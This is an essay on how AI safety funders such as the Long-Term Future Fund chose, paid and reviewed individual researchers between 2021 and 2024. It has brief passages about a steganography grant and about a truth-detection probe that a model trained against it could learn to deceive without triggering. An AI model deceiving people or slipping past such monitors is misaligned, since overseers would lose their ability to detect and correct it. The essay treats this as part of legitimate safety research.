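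Applicants had to explain how the money would help them into a career that reduces catastrophic risks, and how that career could do good. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* (2022) adds that the foundation was less likely to fund people who could get equivalent support elsewhere, and that it aimed to answer within six weeks. The LTFF's target for most applications was half that. Open Philanthropy's questions suited people who had a plausible career plan but no research project yet.

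Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2021) records about $1.77 million over two years, awarded in February 2021. The equivalent figure in the 2022 record of the same title was $4.83 million. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* gives a further total of $6.76 million for 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $753,162 for the career plans of people who had lost their funding when the FTX Future Fund collapsed.

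These sums cover biosecurity, policy and other fields as well as AI, and some of the money paid for tuition, so they do not show how much went to future alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy may still have spent more on these researchers than the LTFF did, since one sixth of the 2021 and 2022 awards would match the $1.09 million in the count above.

Open Philanthropy also supported some research by individuals, and lists a grant of $19,231 to Adam Jermyn for independent alignment research. It ran the Century Fellowship, which Coefficient Giving describes as two years of support for a small group of people early in their careers, with personal funding starting at $100,000. Fellows could choose their own projects.

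The two funders often paid for the same people. In late 2021 the LTFF gave $44,552 to supplement a three-month Open Philanthropy grant for learning to work on alignment infrastructure. Open Philanthropy first paid Andrei Alexandru, a software engineer, to teach himself about AI. The LTFF then gave him $27,645 in July 2021 for a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, and paid for his computing costs in 2023. Hubinger, who assessed the Cambridge grant, wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he generally favoured funding people who cared about AI safety and wanted skills or a qualification in machine learning. Alexandru did not yet know much about AI safety, but Hubinger saw a reasonable chance that he would do good work and no strong sign that he would harm the field.

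## What applicants had to present and how funders decided

Between 2021 and 2023, applicants had to fill in a short form. They described a project, explained how it would reduce risk (the theory of impact), set out their experience, named referees, proposed a budget and chose whether the fund could report the grant publicly. A guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund thought the form should take under two hours once the applicant had a plan, and that the same advice mostly held for the LTFF. Some successful applicants had spent ten minutes on it.

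EA Funds encouraged people to apply even if they doubted their chances or were unsure whether they were eligible. It asked anyone in a hurry to say so on the form, and applicants could name referees without asking their permission first. One commenter was glad to hear that the fund did not reward polish, but expected applicants to keep polishing until the fund told them how long an application should take and published a few that had been good enough.

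Applicants could also ask for privacy, as EA Funds had allowed since 2021. One commenter recalled a note on the form that asking would not count against an individual but would count slightly against an organisation. Linch Zhang, one of the managers, sympathised with people early in their careers who did not want a small grant to tie them publicly to effective altruism. Zhang later became more doubtful, and in the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, written with Parikh and colleagues, suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity only because having a grant made public can be annoying, which is understandable in each case but leaves others knowing less. Another manager disagreed.

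### How detailed the plan had to be

Applicants did not need a complete plan. They could submit a rough idea, say that it was rough, and expect questions from the assessor. They could also set out options, such as $3,000 for a laptop and, if the fund was willing, another $10,000 for a further project. EA Funds sometimes paid people just to work out what to do next. Some grants could be used only for the planned project, while others let grantees do whatever they thought best.

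A research plan needed a question and a way to tackle it. In October 2022, for example, the LTFF gave Hoagy Cunningham $20,000 for six months of research on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking content. Cunningham wanted to use several AI agents to prevent such messages in representations meant for people to read. A manager could ask whether the problem was important and whether the method had a chance of working. The promised output could be modest. An earlier LTFF application form gave the example of a few months' research on an open problem, leading to a few blog posts or videos.

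With an upskilling plan, the manager had to judge whether the activities would turn that applicant into a useful researcher. A mathematician with doctoral-level training received $5,300 in March 2023 to spend three months learning machine learning. They planned to replicate an interpretability paper and, in the longer term, publish write-ups of projects. Replication suits beginners because they don't need an original idea and can check their work against the published result. Jonathan Ng, who had joined the ML Safety Scholars course, received $16,000 to keep studying, document what he learned and visit Berkeley. Magdalena Wache received $62,040 for nine months of part-time research, partly to test whether theoretical work suited her. Such a test can succeed even if the person learns that the work doesn't suit them, although the fund would then have little to show for its money.

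Some upskilling plans deliberately left topics undecided. One grantee set aside a large block of time for a subfield to be chosen later. After a couple of months of replicating reinforcement-learning algorithms, the grantee decided that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, were more important, and switched to them without abandoning the plan. A rigid syllabus would have been easier to check but worse for the grantee, because AI was changing quickly and a beginner can't easily know in advance what to learn.

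### Who was eligible

The fund published its eligibility criteria in mid-2023 at its legal team's request, so they are better evidence of the managers' earlier practice than of what applicants in 2021 had read. Under the criteria, grantees could be at the start of their careers, considering a move to more valuable work, or several years into their field. When a commenter said this seemed to exclude very senior people, a manager replied that the fund welcomed applicants with ten or more years' experience, and that some of the wording was a compromise with other people at Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds.

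Applicants also had to show evidence of the skills needed for their proposed work or study. This could be previous experience, credentials or "a particularly remarkable application". The requirement is easy to meet for upskilling, since someone who wants to learn machine learning needs only the skills to study it, such as mathematics or programming.

A grant generally also had to meet one of two conditions. Either the project itself could do a lot to improve humanity's long-term prospects, or the money would help a person do more good over their career, for example by paying for a course or time to study. Applicants under the first condition did not have to share the fund's aims. Those under the second had to show a strong interest in a priority area, such as risks from advanced AI, through past experience, credentials or an application that demonstrated knowledge of the field.

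### From application to decision

The managers began by rejecting applications that were out of scope or clearly too weak. A manager at EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund once said that the LTFF rejected 40% of its applications at this stage. The share was lower later on, at 19% (153 of 825 applications) from May 2023 to March 2024.

Each remaining application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who assessed its benefits, drawbacks and cost. This could include consulting outsiders. For one biosecurity grant, Zhang asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the reasoning with a researcher outside academia. The principal investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant passed if its average score exceeded the funding bar, which varied between 2.0 and 2.9 in these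 years as money became scarcer.

Because the fund used an average, strong enthusiasm from one manager could make up for lukewarm support from others. If the bar were 2.5, an application with scores of +5, +2 and +1 would pass with an average of about 2.7. One with scores of +3, +2 and +2 would fail with an average of about 2.3, even though no manager scored it below +2.

The managers were mostly judging how likely an application was to meet the funding threshold, so they scored carefully only when it was close. A +4 did not mean that a grant would do twice as much good as a +2. The scores also may not have been independent. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a separate fund, used almost the same procedure, and its *Our grantmaking process* invites the other managers to read the principal investigator's assessment before they score. If the LTFF's managers did the same, the first opinion probably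 influenced the others to score similarly. In 2019 the LTFF's managers had mostly scored on their own and talked afterwards. The newer system saved a great deal of time, but it gave one person more influence over each result.

Funders rarely made explicit estimates of cost-effectiveness. One manager guessed that colleagues made them for 5–20% of grants, and said it might not make sense to repeat them for every similar application. Habryka had made rough calculations for whole classes of grants, such as independent research, and then applied rules of thumb to individual cases.

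Another manager usually compared an application with a "breakeven" grant, one only just worth making. If the breakeven grant cost $20,000 and the new one $50,000, the manager would ask whether five breakeven grants would do more good than two like the new one, since either option would cost $100,000. This accounted for cost without putting a number on the reduction in risk, which nobody could measure. But the manager needed an accurate idea of what a breakeven grant achieved, and the fund had little data on that for upskilling grants. In mid-2023 it had some lightweight internal checks and hoped to publish fuller evaluations later.

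When the managers disagreed, they leaned towards funding an application if one of them was very keen and the others were more neutral. Zhang and colleagues explain that a few grants may account for most of the good a fund does, and that one person's excitement is a better sign of such a grant than general mild approval. The policy addressed Habryka's 2019 complaint that the fund's voting favoured applications everyone found vaguely good.

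The managers reviewed a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development more thoroughly than the policy required. The non-profit maintained about 15 websites and other projects for newcomers to AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, but two managers who had looked at it in detail were not convinced that it was good enough to fund. Some worried that the group was taking on too many projects, and that weak websites would give newcomers a poor impression of the field. Habryka did not especially like any single project, but had heard of many people the group had helped. The managers approved the grant by vote.

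The policy has a drawback that the managers' explanation omits. When several people judge the same uncertain project, the most enthusiastic is the most likely to have overestimated it. That may be acceptable for a six-month stipend, where the likely loss is the money. The risk is more serious when a bad project could damage the field, and the sceptics' reasons then deserve more weight than a neutral score gives them.

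### Two decisions by Thomas Larsen

Larsen, a guest manager, explained how he decided on two interpretability grants. One was $167,480 for Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos, who wanted six more months on a project they had begun at MATS. That comes to just under $42,000 each, including any costs.

The team was building on *Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes a statement, that corresponds to whether the statement is true. Such a direction would let a researcher compare a model's answers with what it internally represents as true, and so catch it being dishonest. Their method uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so the probabilities a truth detector gives to the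 two should add up to 1.

Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed. He thought getting models to reveal what they know was an important part of the alignment problem, but he doubted that this approach would contribute much to a full solution. At best he expected slightly better monitoring. He thought the detector would work in ordinary cases but fail once developers trained a model against it, because the model could learn to deceive without triggering the detector. A company might therefore find out that its system was deceiving people but be unable to fix it, and would have to choose between carrying on and training against its only warning sign. Larsen still saw some value in the warning, because it could strengthen the case for stopping before the systems became more capable.

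Larsen was a little more hopeful about the team. They had done reasonable work at MATS, including starting to replicate the original paper. Their application was not very specific, but they had listed ideas for extending the paper in a LessWrong post, and Larsen highlighted two. One was to connect the method to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what individual parts of a network do. The other was to check two statements at once. A detector that answers 50% to everything satisfies the rule about *q* and *not q*, so that rule alone is a weak test. Two statements give more rules to check, such as that *p and q* cannot be more probable than *p*. Larsen did not find these ideas amazing, but he thought they were sensible to try and expected better ones to come from examining the results.

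None of the four had an established research record, though they had published several papers. Strong references from Burns and John Wentworth made Larsen "a lot more excited" about the project. Burns knew the method better than anyone, so his opinion of the team's technical ability was useful. But he also had an obvious reason to want others to extend his paper, so his reference is better evidence about the team than about the research direction.

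The other grant was $50,000 to Joseph Bloom for six months' work on decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions much as a language model learns to choose the next word. Here Larsen liked the research itself. Bloom had already found circuits (groups of connected parts that do a particular job) in a small model trained in a simple environment. The write-up was solid and changed Larsen's expectations about what kind of mechanisms such training produces in a model.

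Larsen was especially interested in directions Bloom had found that seemed to correspond to the model's preferences. They might be a first step towards finding the part of an AI system that represents its goal and changing that goal, though researchers would also have to understand the circuits that pursue it. He thought few people were doing interpretability on models trained by reinforcement learning. A referee described Bloom as very motivated and among the top three participants in ARENA, a technical training programme.

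Larsen then considered what Bloom would do without the grant. Bloom would try other funders and, if that failed, look for one of the safety jobs Larsen had encouraged Bloom to apply for. The grant could have done harm by keeping Bloom out of such a job, but Larsen thought Bloom would probably not get one. He did not discuss the four-person team's alternatives in this way, although the question applies equally to them.

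Bloom's application was stronger on nearly every point Larsen raised. Bloom had a finished first result in a direction Larsen believed in, whereas the team had begun a replication in a direction he doubted. Both applications met the bar for funding, and the team's references seem to have been a large part of why its application did.

### Setting the stipend

When the managers wanted to fund someone, they usually based the amount on about 70% of what the person could earn for similar work in industry where they would be working, especially if the grantee was new. The principal investigator compared this figure with the request. If the two were close, the grantee got the amount requested. If not, the investigator might adjust the amount based on factors such as the person's track record. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh, then reviewed the amount.

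For a hypothetical software engineer who could earn $120,000 a year, 70 per cent is $84,000, or $42,000 for six months. The managers would probably grant a request for $40,000 in full, and cut one for $60,000 unless the engineer had an unusually good record. They might raise a request for $25,000, but Parikh wrote that they were more likely to reduce a high request than to raise a low one. The rule therefore did more to prevent overpayment than underpayment, and newcomers who did not know the usual rates were most at risk of being underpaid.

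Habryka wanted a figure that applicants could work out for themselves, without much negotiation. He thought that stipends that were too low would keep capable people in industry, and that overly high ones would attract people who liked the idea of being paid with little supervision and little need to show progress. He also thought that self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. On those figures, the engineer's $84,000 would equal a salary of $60,000 to $70,000, or 50–58% of the industry wage.

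One commenter asked why the LTFF did not pay academic rates, such as those on the University of California's salary scale, since most of the individuals it funded were doing something close to academic research. The reply was that professors receive much of their reward as prestige, tenure and power over their graduate students, none of which the LTFF could offer, so it had to compete with money, as companies do. Others objected that the salary scale included campuses in cheaper places and left out consulting income. One person found a Berkeley computer science professor earning over $300,000, while another found a second-year assistant professor earning about $150,000. Famous professors are also a poor comparison, because most grantees were at the level of a graduate student, a postdoctoral researcher or a new professor.

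The reply explains why a grant should pay more than a university post with the same duties, but it does not show that industry pay is the right starting point for everyone. Parikh argued that many grantees could easily get jobs in technology or finance, and some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Starting from industry pay makes sense for them, because the fund was competing with those employers, but less sense for someone whose realistic alternative was a doctoral stipend. A fund that wanted to buy as much research as possible would pay that person less, though it might then seem to punish people for choosing academia.

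### When another funder has already said no

If other funders have already looked closely at promising applications and declined them, the applications still in circulation will be worse than they appear. Zhang (2023) warned new grantmakers and rich donors about this problem in *Select examples of adverse selection*. Some donors had told one of Zhang's colleagues that they backed projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them and they could do it faster. The colleague found that the LTFF had already rejected several of these projects.

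Zhang gave anonymised examples, some with altered or merged details. An academic proposed what looked like a new line of research, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field said it was already common in that subfield. Another applicant had endorsements from community members and used many buzzwords, but the managers could not see how the work differed from research that makes AI more capable. A third had produced nothing from an earlier grant, not even a negative result or an explanation. In other cases Zhang found credible evidence of serious misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data.

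Perhaps the most common case on the list was an applicant the fund had paid before, whose results were mediocre enough that the managers preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Zhang added that the managers refused most applications because they did not expect the results to justify the cost, not because of hidden problems.

The fund usually did not publish the reasons for its decisions. Some rested on confidential information, and publishing them would have taken time, humiliated people with little power and discouraged others from applying. Zhang also worried that other funders would treat one manager's subjective opinion as fact. Even applicants rarely received specific explanations. Zhang once wrote detailed feedback for someone but was talked out of sending it, and later thought that was probably right.

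Funders can also be too cautious. While Zhang was looking into minor concerns about an applicant, another funder paid the applicant, apparently without the same checks. As far as Zhang could tell later, none of the concerns came true. A funder who treats every earlier refusal as a warning would also repeat the first funder's mistakes, which defeats much of the purpose of having several funders.

A commenter involved with Manifund, the regranting platform, thought it should not spend much effort screening out harmful projects, because funding early projects is like investing in start-ups, where one huge success can make up for many failures. In the commenter's example, one project out of 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing. Funding them all gives +600, and careful screening might reject the valuable one. But if two are worth +1,000 each and three are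 worth −1,000 each, funding them all gives −1,000, and screening becomes essential. The commenter believed the real world was more like the first case. Another reader objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant might fund someone who mishandles dangerous information. Most upskilling grants seem closer to the first case, since someone who studies for three months and gives up has harmed nobody.

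Other readers suggested a private channel for funders to ask each other about applicants. The LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had already exchanged such information for about a year, though data protection made this difficult for most applications. Manifund had checked with other funders on only two of its first 20 or so grants, mostly because it did not want to bother them. One critic argued that a private network would make some of the problems worse, because a judgement too subjective to publish is also too subjective to share where the applicant cannot answer it. The critic preferred to make serious misconduct public and let other funders judge the rest for themselves. Zhang partly agreed, and wanted a much higher bar for sharing doubts about competence than possible problems of character.

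Independent researchers have particular reason to worry about such a network. After working alone for a year on one fund's money, they may have nobody outside that fund who knows their work well enough to dispute a bad reference, whereas an employee may have colleagues who can.

### The plan and the person

The managers often funded people whose theory of impact they did not believe. In April 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for Alex Turner, the former doctoral student who had worked on impact measures, to spend a year on a theory of how training shapes an AI system's values and on related interpretability research. Habryka strongly disagreed with most of Turner's research directions but considered the grants to Turner among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner had repeatedly produced more insight than expected from an approach Habryka had thought fruitless, and Habryka wanted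 to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong.

Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 towards two years of mathematical research on alignment. Habryka had engaged relatively little with its central ideas and had found nobody who could explain them to him in a straightforward way. He relied on good references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions, which seemed to him to show a deep understanding of the problem. He warned that he did not particularly trust his own predictions about what the research would achieve.

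Funders gave even more weight to the person when a grant was for training. Managers granted Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 to build skills during a master's degree at Stanford. Some were sceptical about the research Mukobi proposed, but did not treat this as decisive. They compared Mukobi with the weaker MATS graduates they might otherwise fund, and judged that Mukobi was better than the typical MATS graduate at finding a direction and working without being pushed.

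Zhang's description of a typical borderline application supports the same conclusion. The applicant is finishing or has just finished a degree at a leading university, has joined a reading group or gone to a conference, and wants six to twelve months to study or pursue a project. Sometimes a fairly prominent mentor is excited about the project but the managers are not. Zhang's opinion would improve with more dedication, a better track record or signs of exceptional talent. These are all facts about the applicant, and Zhang does not list a better argument for the project among them.

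A theory of impact was still a minimum requirement. Managers turned down projects they could not distinguish from ordinary research on making AI more capable, and a mentor's enthusiasm did not guarantee a grant. One manager opposed funding people on talent alone, arguing that low-quality work dilutes a field and attracts more low-quality work. Applicants without much of a record could also win grants for cheap projects with a clear purpose. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing time on a first technical safety project, a test of whether models that learn to follow instructions in one setting still do so in very different ones. The managers liked it because it was inexpensive, feasible and aimed at an obvious problem.

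Nearly all of this evidence comes from grants the managers approved and chose to explain, so it may understate how often applications were rejected for a weak theory of impact. The managers seem to have checked that a plan was reasonable and harmless, and then decided mainly on the person. This is defensible in a field where specialists disagree about almost every research direction, since managers who funded only plans they found convincing would mostly fund people who agreed with them. But it favours applicants whose ability is already visible. The ARM Fund also prefers people with a track record, but is open to newcomers to AI safety who show other signs that they may do great work. A newcomer with no relevant record and no referee the managers trusted needed a remarkable application.

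## How progress was judged after the money was paid

In a public Q&A held by the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2020, Adam Gleave said that all grantees had to submit progress reports on how they had spent the money, which the Centre for Effective Altruism required as part of its checks on grants. The reports could show that a stipend had been spent as intended, but this didn't mean the project had succeeded. The fund's managers evaluated the work itself in detail only if the grantee applied for a renewal. They also informally reviewed past grants that had been controversial or had seemed to go especially well or badly. Gleave wanted a more systematic approach, but thought many of the grants were too small for a full evaluation to be worthwhile.

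Grantees largely set their own targets. The purposes that Zhang and colleagues list for grants from May 2023 to March 2024 usually come from the applications, though managers occasionally reworded them when a project's scope had changed. Some include a product that a manager could check for at the end. Philip Quirke, who received $61,000 for six months of study, was to produce a paper and some software tools. Bart Bussmann, who received $9,057 for a two-month test of his suitability for alignment research, was to write a reflection on how it went. Few grants in the list had firmer conditions, but Cindy Wu received a four-month stipend of $5,004 on condition that she spend at least one month on unpaid projects.

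The managers said the fund would not give another grant to someone who had produced nothing. A harsher penalty would have made little sense, because the fund deliberately backed projects that would probably fail.

Coefficient Giving requires even less written reporting, with no formal reports by default, although the law sometimes obliges it to collect a short one. It aims to check in with grantees every six months by call, online form or email. This guidance covers grantees in general. Many LTFF stipends lasted six months or less, so a check-in on that schedule would have come after the money was spent.

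### Other people's judgement

Most grantees could show their work to people who had no obligation to them. A reader of a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum (a related site for technical work) might point out a mistake, and a manager could read both the post and the reply. When someone at the 2020 session asked the managers how they would spend $1 billion, Habryka suggested that about $100 million over ten years could go to expanding LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and paying researchers who worked mainly there. He also wanted to build a system of peer evaluation to hold those researchers accountable. Ordinary comments are a poor substitute for such a system because they depend on who happens to be interested at the time.

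Academic review is more thorough but slower. The fund paid $40,000 for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn research published on LessWrong into academic papers, with help from outside writers. The research was on steering a neural network by adding chosen values to its internal activations while it runs. The managers wanted criticism from academics, and hoped that hiring writers would make this possible without taking much of senior researchers' time. (They also worried that better steering would make AI more profitable and so speed up its development.) Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that both papers were available as preprints, but Zhang did not think that a conference or journal had formally published either.

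Some grantees had a mentor who could advise them during the work. In August 2023 Bilal Chughtai received $48,084 for six months of study and interpretability research, supervised by Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher. In October he received another grant of $42,460 to work with David Bau, a professor. Nathaniel Monson, who received $70,000 to move into alignment, had a university professor as an adviser and planned to solve one of the 200 open problems in interpretability that Nanda had published. A manager with little technical knowledge can ask about a specific problem from such a list, knowing that an expert considers it worth solving.

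Grantees also mentored other grantees. Aysajan Eziz apprenticed with John Wentworth, and in June 2023 the fund paid $50,000 for Jay Bailey to work on Joseph Bloom's decision transformer project, four months after it had funded Bloom. This gave Bloom a colleague, which independent researchers usually lack. But if the managers had overrated the project, the second grant added to the money they had misspent on it.

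Funders could also avoid the problem by paying for finished work. In October 2023 Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas each received $14,880 for a completed study of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises hard for it. The managers could read the results before deciding, and two months later they awarded Kwa $75,000 for six months of new research. Funding work this way routinely would require far less guesswork, but it would exclude anyone who couldn't afford to work unpaid first.

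A future employer was often the most careful judge of people who were learning rather than doing research. Gleave argued that organisations are reluctant to hire people who might turn out either very good or very bad, because dismissing staff hurts morale and internships take a lot of a supervisor's time. A grant gave such a person some months to build a portfolio, which an organisation could then examine much more carefully than the fund was likely to, since the organisation was choosing a colleague.

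### Renewal as the main check

Gleave said at the session that the Long-Term Future Fund was happy to renew a grant if the applicant had made strong progress and working independently was still their best option. He expected most grants not to be renewed, because many paid for a career change or a single project. He also said the bar was usually higher the second time, because the fund could take a chance on someone unproven with a first grant but would have some evidence of their progress by the second application. When he recommended $14,125 for an anonymous applicant's three-month project on a new interpretability tool, he called the idea speculative and thought the grant worth renewing if the results showed promise.

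Alex Turner's grants show how large repeat funding could become. After the $30,000 grant in 2019, Turner received another $30,000 in 2020 to study when and why AI designs would seek power over their environment, and $30,000 in 2021 for work on avoiding side effects. In 2022 the fund added $31,500 to a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. In March 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team of five led by Turner, for the steering research that Thiergart and MacDiarmid were also working on. In April it approved the $220,000 for a year of Turner's own time, nearly twice the $121,500 total of Turner's individual grants from 2019 to 2022.

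Habryka had doubted Turner's research directions from the start. In 2019 he had relied on the enthusiasm of researchers he trusted, but by 2023 he could point to what Turner had done. He thought the theorems about power-seeking were worth having, but regretted their formal, academic presentation, which had led people to read too much into them. Turner seemed to regret this too. Habryka thought the steering research was an obvious thing to try, and he wanted the field to do much more work like it. He thought it was more important to reward work like this, which had proved him partly wrong, than work whose effects he was already sure of.

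Surprise is a sensible test for a manager who doubts a whole approach, because surprising a sceptic is harder than winning a supporter's approval. But the test only works if the sceptic reads the work closely and is willing to admit being surprised. Donors also could not check Habryka's reasoning, because he said he lacked the space to explain how Turner's results had changed his mind.

Wentworth's grants grew similarly. He received $30,000 in November 2019, and in late 2021 the managers arranged $50,000 from a private donor for six months of general research. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Evan Hubinger wrote that Wentworth's work had consistently impressed him and that Wentworth was experienced enough to be trusted with an open-ended grant. The fund then awarded Wentworth $180,000 for a year in September 2022 and $200,000 for another year in January 2024, twice the annual rate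 of the 2021 grant.

The last of these grants was for research on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to divide the world into the same concepts. Wentworth proposed to build products based on the theory and use them to get feedback on it. A product's failure can give a theorist evidence that a fund manager can't, although the product may fail for reasons unrelated to the theory.

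The fund could also keep closer control by making short grants and renewing them. For two years it gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months. In that time Smith moved from building language-model tools for alignment researchers to studying how rewards shape a system's values, and then to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking down a network's activations into parts that people can interpret. Regular renewals allowed these changes of direction and gave the managers a chance every six months to stop funding the work.

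Fund managers also showed some patience with grantees who had a good record. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received his first LTFF grant in 2019. The fund later gave him $121,575 for another year of work, even though he had gone about a year without a new video before releasing a long one. The managers cited the quality of his earlier videos, which typically had 100,000 to 200,000 views.

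Grantees who had produced little with an earlier grant could still come close to getting another. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional applications, blended from real ones, to show donors what it would pay for at different levels of funding. In one, a computer science PhD graduate asks for $85,000 to spend a year moving into agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. The fund had already paid this person to learn about machine learning safety, "without substantial results". The fund's managers would have rejected the application at their current funding bar of 2.9 and at the earlier bar of 2.5, but might have accepted it at the bar of 2.0 that they used until November 2022.

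A disappointing first grant therefore did not automatically disqualify an applicant when money was plentiful, even one who wanted to change subject and asked for more than twice the fund's average grant. In the same exercise, a junior software engineer who wanted $40,000 to continue alignment research at a notable institution ranked even lower. These comparisons are rough, because the managers chose the applications at random and left out most of what they would have known about each applicant. Managers who believe that first attempts often fail for reasons unrelated to ability would be right to consider a second, but they need to find out why the first one failed, and a brief progress report may not include the reason.

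### Work the managers could not follow

The fund's $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy in 2023 was also a renewal, following a grant of similar size in late 2020. The new grant covered half of Kosoy's stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. Kosoy had published results in a series of blog posts, but the mathematics was so dense that Habryka still relied mainly on references to evaluate the work. His best guess was that the research would expose confusions and mistaken assumptions in how people expect machine intelligence to work.

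MIRI's willingness to pay half is better evidence than a favourable reference, since it cost MIRI money. But most people who can assess very specialised work already find it interesting, and they may be too generous. The fund was able to send three of its 2019 projects to MIRI's researchers for assessment, but by 2023 it was making hundreds of grants across many subfields.

Experts also disagreed about work that was easier to follow. Zhang thought the research on sparse autoencoders, by Smith and other independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior figure in the field who read a draft strongly objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on, while the independent work had settled nothing. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing,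 and admitted to lacking the technical knowledge to decide. In this case the managers had a published paper and closely related work to compare it with, both of which they lacked for a typical six-month project.

Fund managers also had very little time. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal wrote that they generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund. Usually one manager evaluated an application and Bergal, as chair, then reviewed it. She wrote that the fund changed during her time there from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Several managers had left since 2020, so a renewal application might well go to someone who had not assessed the first grant.

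A former manager replied that they had not returned to the fund because they had become sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision. The manager wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. Full-time staff could have called grantees halfway through a project and noticed when one was stuck. But they would have been no better at judging Kosoy's mathematics, and might have relied on outside opinions even more.

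A decision and payment typically took five to ten weeks, so someone on a six-month stipend had to reapply that far ahead to avoid a gap in income, with perhaps only sixteen weeks of work to show. That is long enough to replicate a paper or write several posts, but often too short to find out whether a theoretical idea leads anywhere. It therefore made sense for people on short grants to choose projects that would look finished by week sixteen. Some grants were longer. The managers gave Kosoy two years, and some newcomers got a full year.

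Visible work was also easier to credit. The managers thought Miles's other activities, such as privately advising researchers on how to present their work, were probably less valuable than his videos, but said this was hard to judge because much of the evidence was private. If an independent researcher spends a month helping others with their projects, that help is similarly hard to judge at renewal, and the researcher has no office colleagues to vouch for it.

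### Working alone

At the 2020 session, one participant praised the fund for freeing people from having to please universities and more conventional funders. The same person worried that grants rarely led to second or third grants, and that people would go back to safer jobs when the money ran out. Habryka shared this worry and said the fund had not found a great solution. It sometimes forwarded applications to other funders but had no systematic programme to help grantees find their next source of income.

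Gleave thought it was hard for people to do great work independently. He saw the grants largely as a bridge for people who would probably meet an organisation's hiring standard in a few years. Before supporting long-term independent work, he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Other managers were more willing to support it because they distrusted the incentives in established organisations, especially universities. Gleave said he might change his mind if flourishing communities formed among independent researchers. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped, but working alone still seemed to him much worse than having a job, particularly for anyone who later wanted a conventional career.

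One commenter claimed that independent research had already been shown to work, because the founders of the first AI safety organisations had no mentors in the field and independent researchers in 2020 had more support than those founders did. The commenter was helping to build looser networks based on personal connections, which could grow faster than organisations could hire. The history is encouraging, but the comparison includes only founders, for whom working alone went well, and omits anyone who tried it in the same years and gave up.

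Some of the practical problems had partial solutions. A board member of IGDORE, a virtual research institute, explained that such institutes can receive academic grants on behalf of independent researchers and formally employ them, which may help with healthcare and benefits. Another commenter calculated that, for their own project in the United States, they would lose money by joining an institution, even before it deducted overheads, but said that joining would save a lot of hassle. Researchers employed by such an institute may still have nobody to ask whether their ideas are good.

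Money could also run short in the middle of a project. Adam Shimi, an independent alignment researcher on an LTFF grant, found that tight finances were making him less productive, and the fund gave him another $17,355 in late 2021. Others struggled to get an answer. In 2023 someone who had applied at the end of April wrote that after four months they had received no decision and no reply to two emails, and a manager apologised. A grantee who waited that long for a renewal would have gone unpaid for most of the length of a typical stipend. Wentworth generally heard back within about a month, which helps explain why he could recommend independent research to others.

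One reader of the fund's 2023 post on fictional grants asked how the fund managers evaluated results from independent researchers and the success of upskilling grants, and how people who lived on grants avoided gaps between them.

### Confidential grants

People can use public posts and papers to check on a grantee only if they know who received a grant. In November 2021, Bergal and a colleague announced that EA Funds applicants could choose not to have a public report (abergal and Jonas_, 2021, *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*).

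In the discussion that followed, Bergal said several people had told the fund they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Some might worry about future job applications, for example, or need money for mental health support. She wanted the LTFF to become a default source of funding for individuals, and believed the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency. Her argument is strongest for small grants to newcomers, who may want to try alignment research for three months without the attempt appearing in later searches for their name.

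One donor proposed publishing the type of each grant without the recipient's name. Bergal liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of being listed even by broad category. Another donor feared that donations would disappear into "mysterious black holes". The new interim lead of EA Funds replied that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, so that donors' money did not go to projects they could not see. That reply is hard to reconcile with the LTFF's figures for January 2022 to April 2023, when 52 grantees asked for no public report and the fund referred only two grants elsewhere. Those 52 grantees received $1.41 million, more than a tenth of the money the fund granted in that period.

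When these figures came out in 2023, a manager noted that most of the anonymous grants were for $30,000 or less, although the larger ones accounted for more of the money. One commenter was happy for junior researchers with small grants to remain anonymous but wanted more openness about people paid at a rate of around $200,000 a year. The manager suggested letting donors reserve their gifts for public grants. The commenter thought this would make no difference, since the fund could pay for the anonymous grants out of everyone else's donations. The manager disagreed, arguing that if 10% of the money went to anonymous grants and 80% of donations were reserved for public ones, half of the other 20% would have to cover the anonymous grants, and those donors might become less enthusiastic.

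The fund also listed some grants by purpose and amount without naming the grantee, much as the donor had proposed. From May 2023 to March 2024, 25 grantees who received a total of $790,251 chose this option, and another 13 who received $529,819 chose not to be listed at all. Donors can see from an anonymous entry what kind of work they are paying for, but they cannot look up the results or tell if none have appeared.

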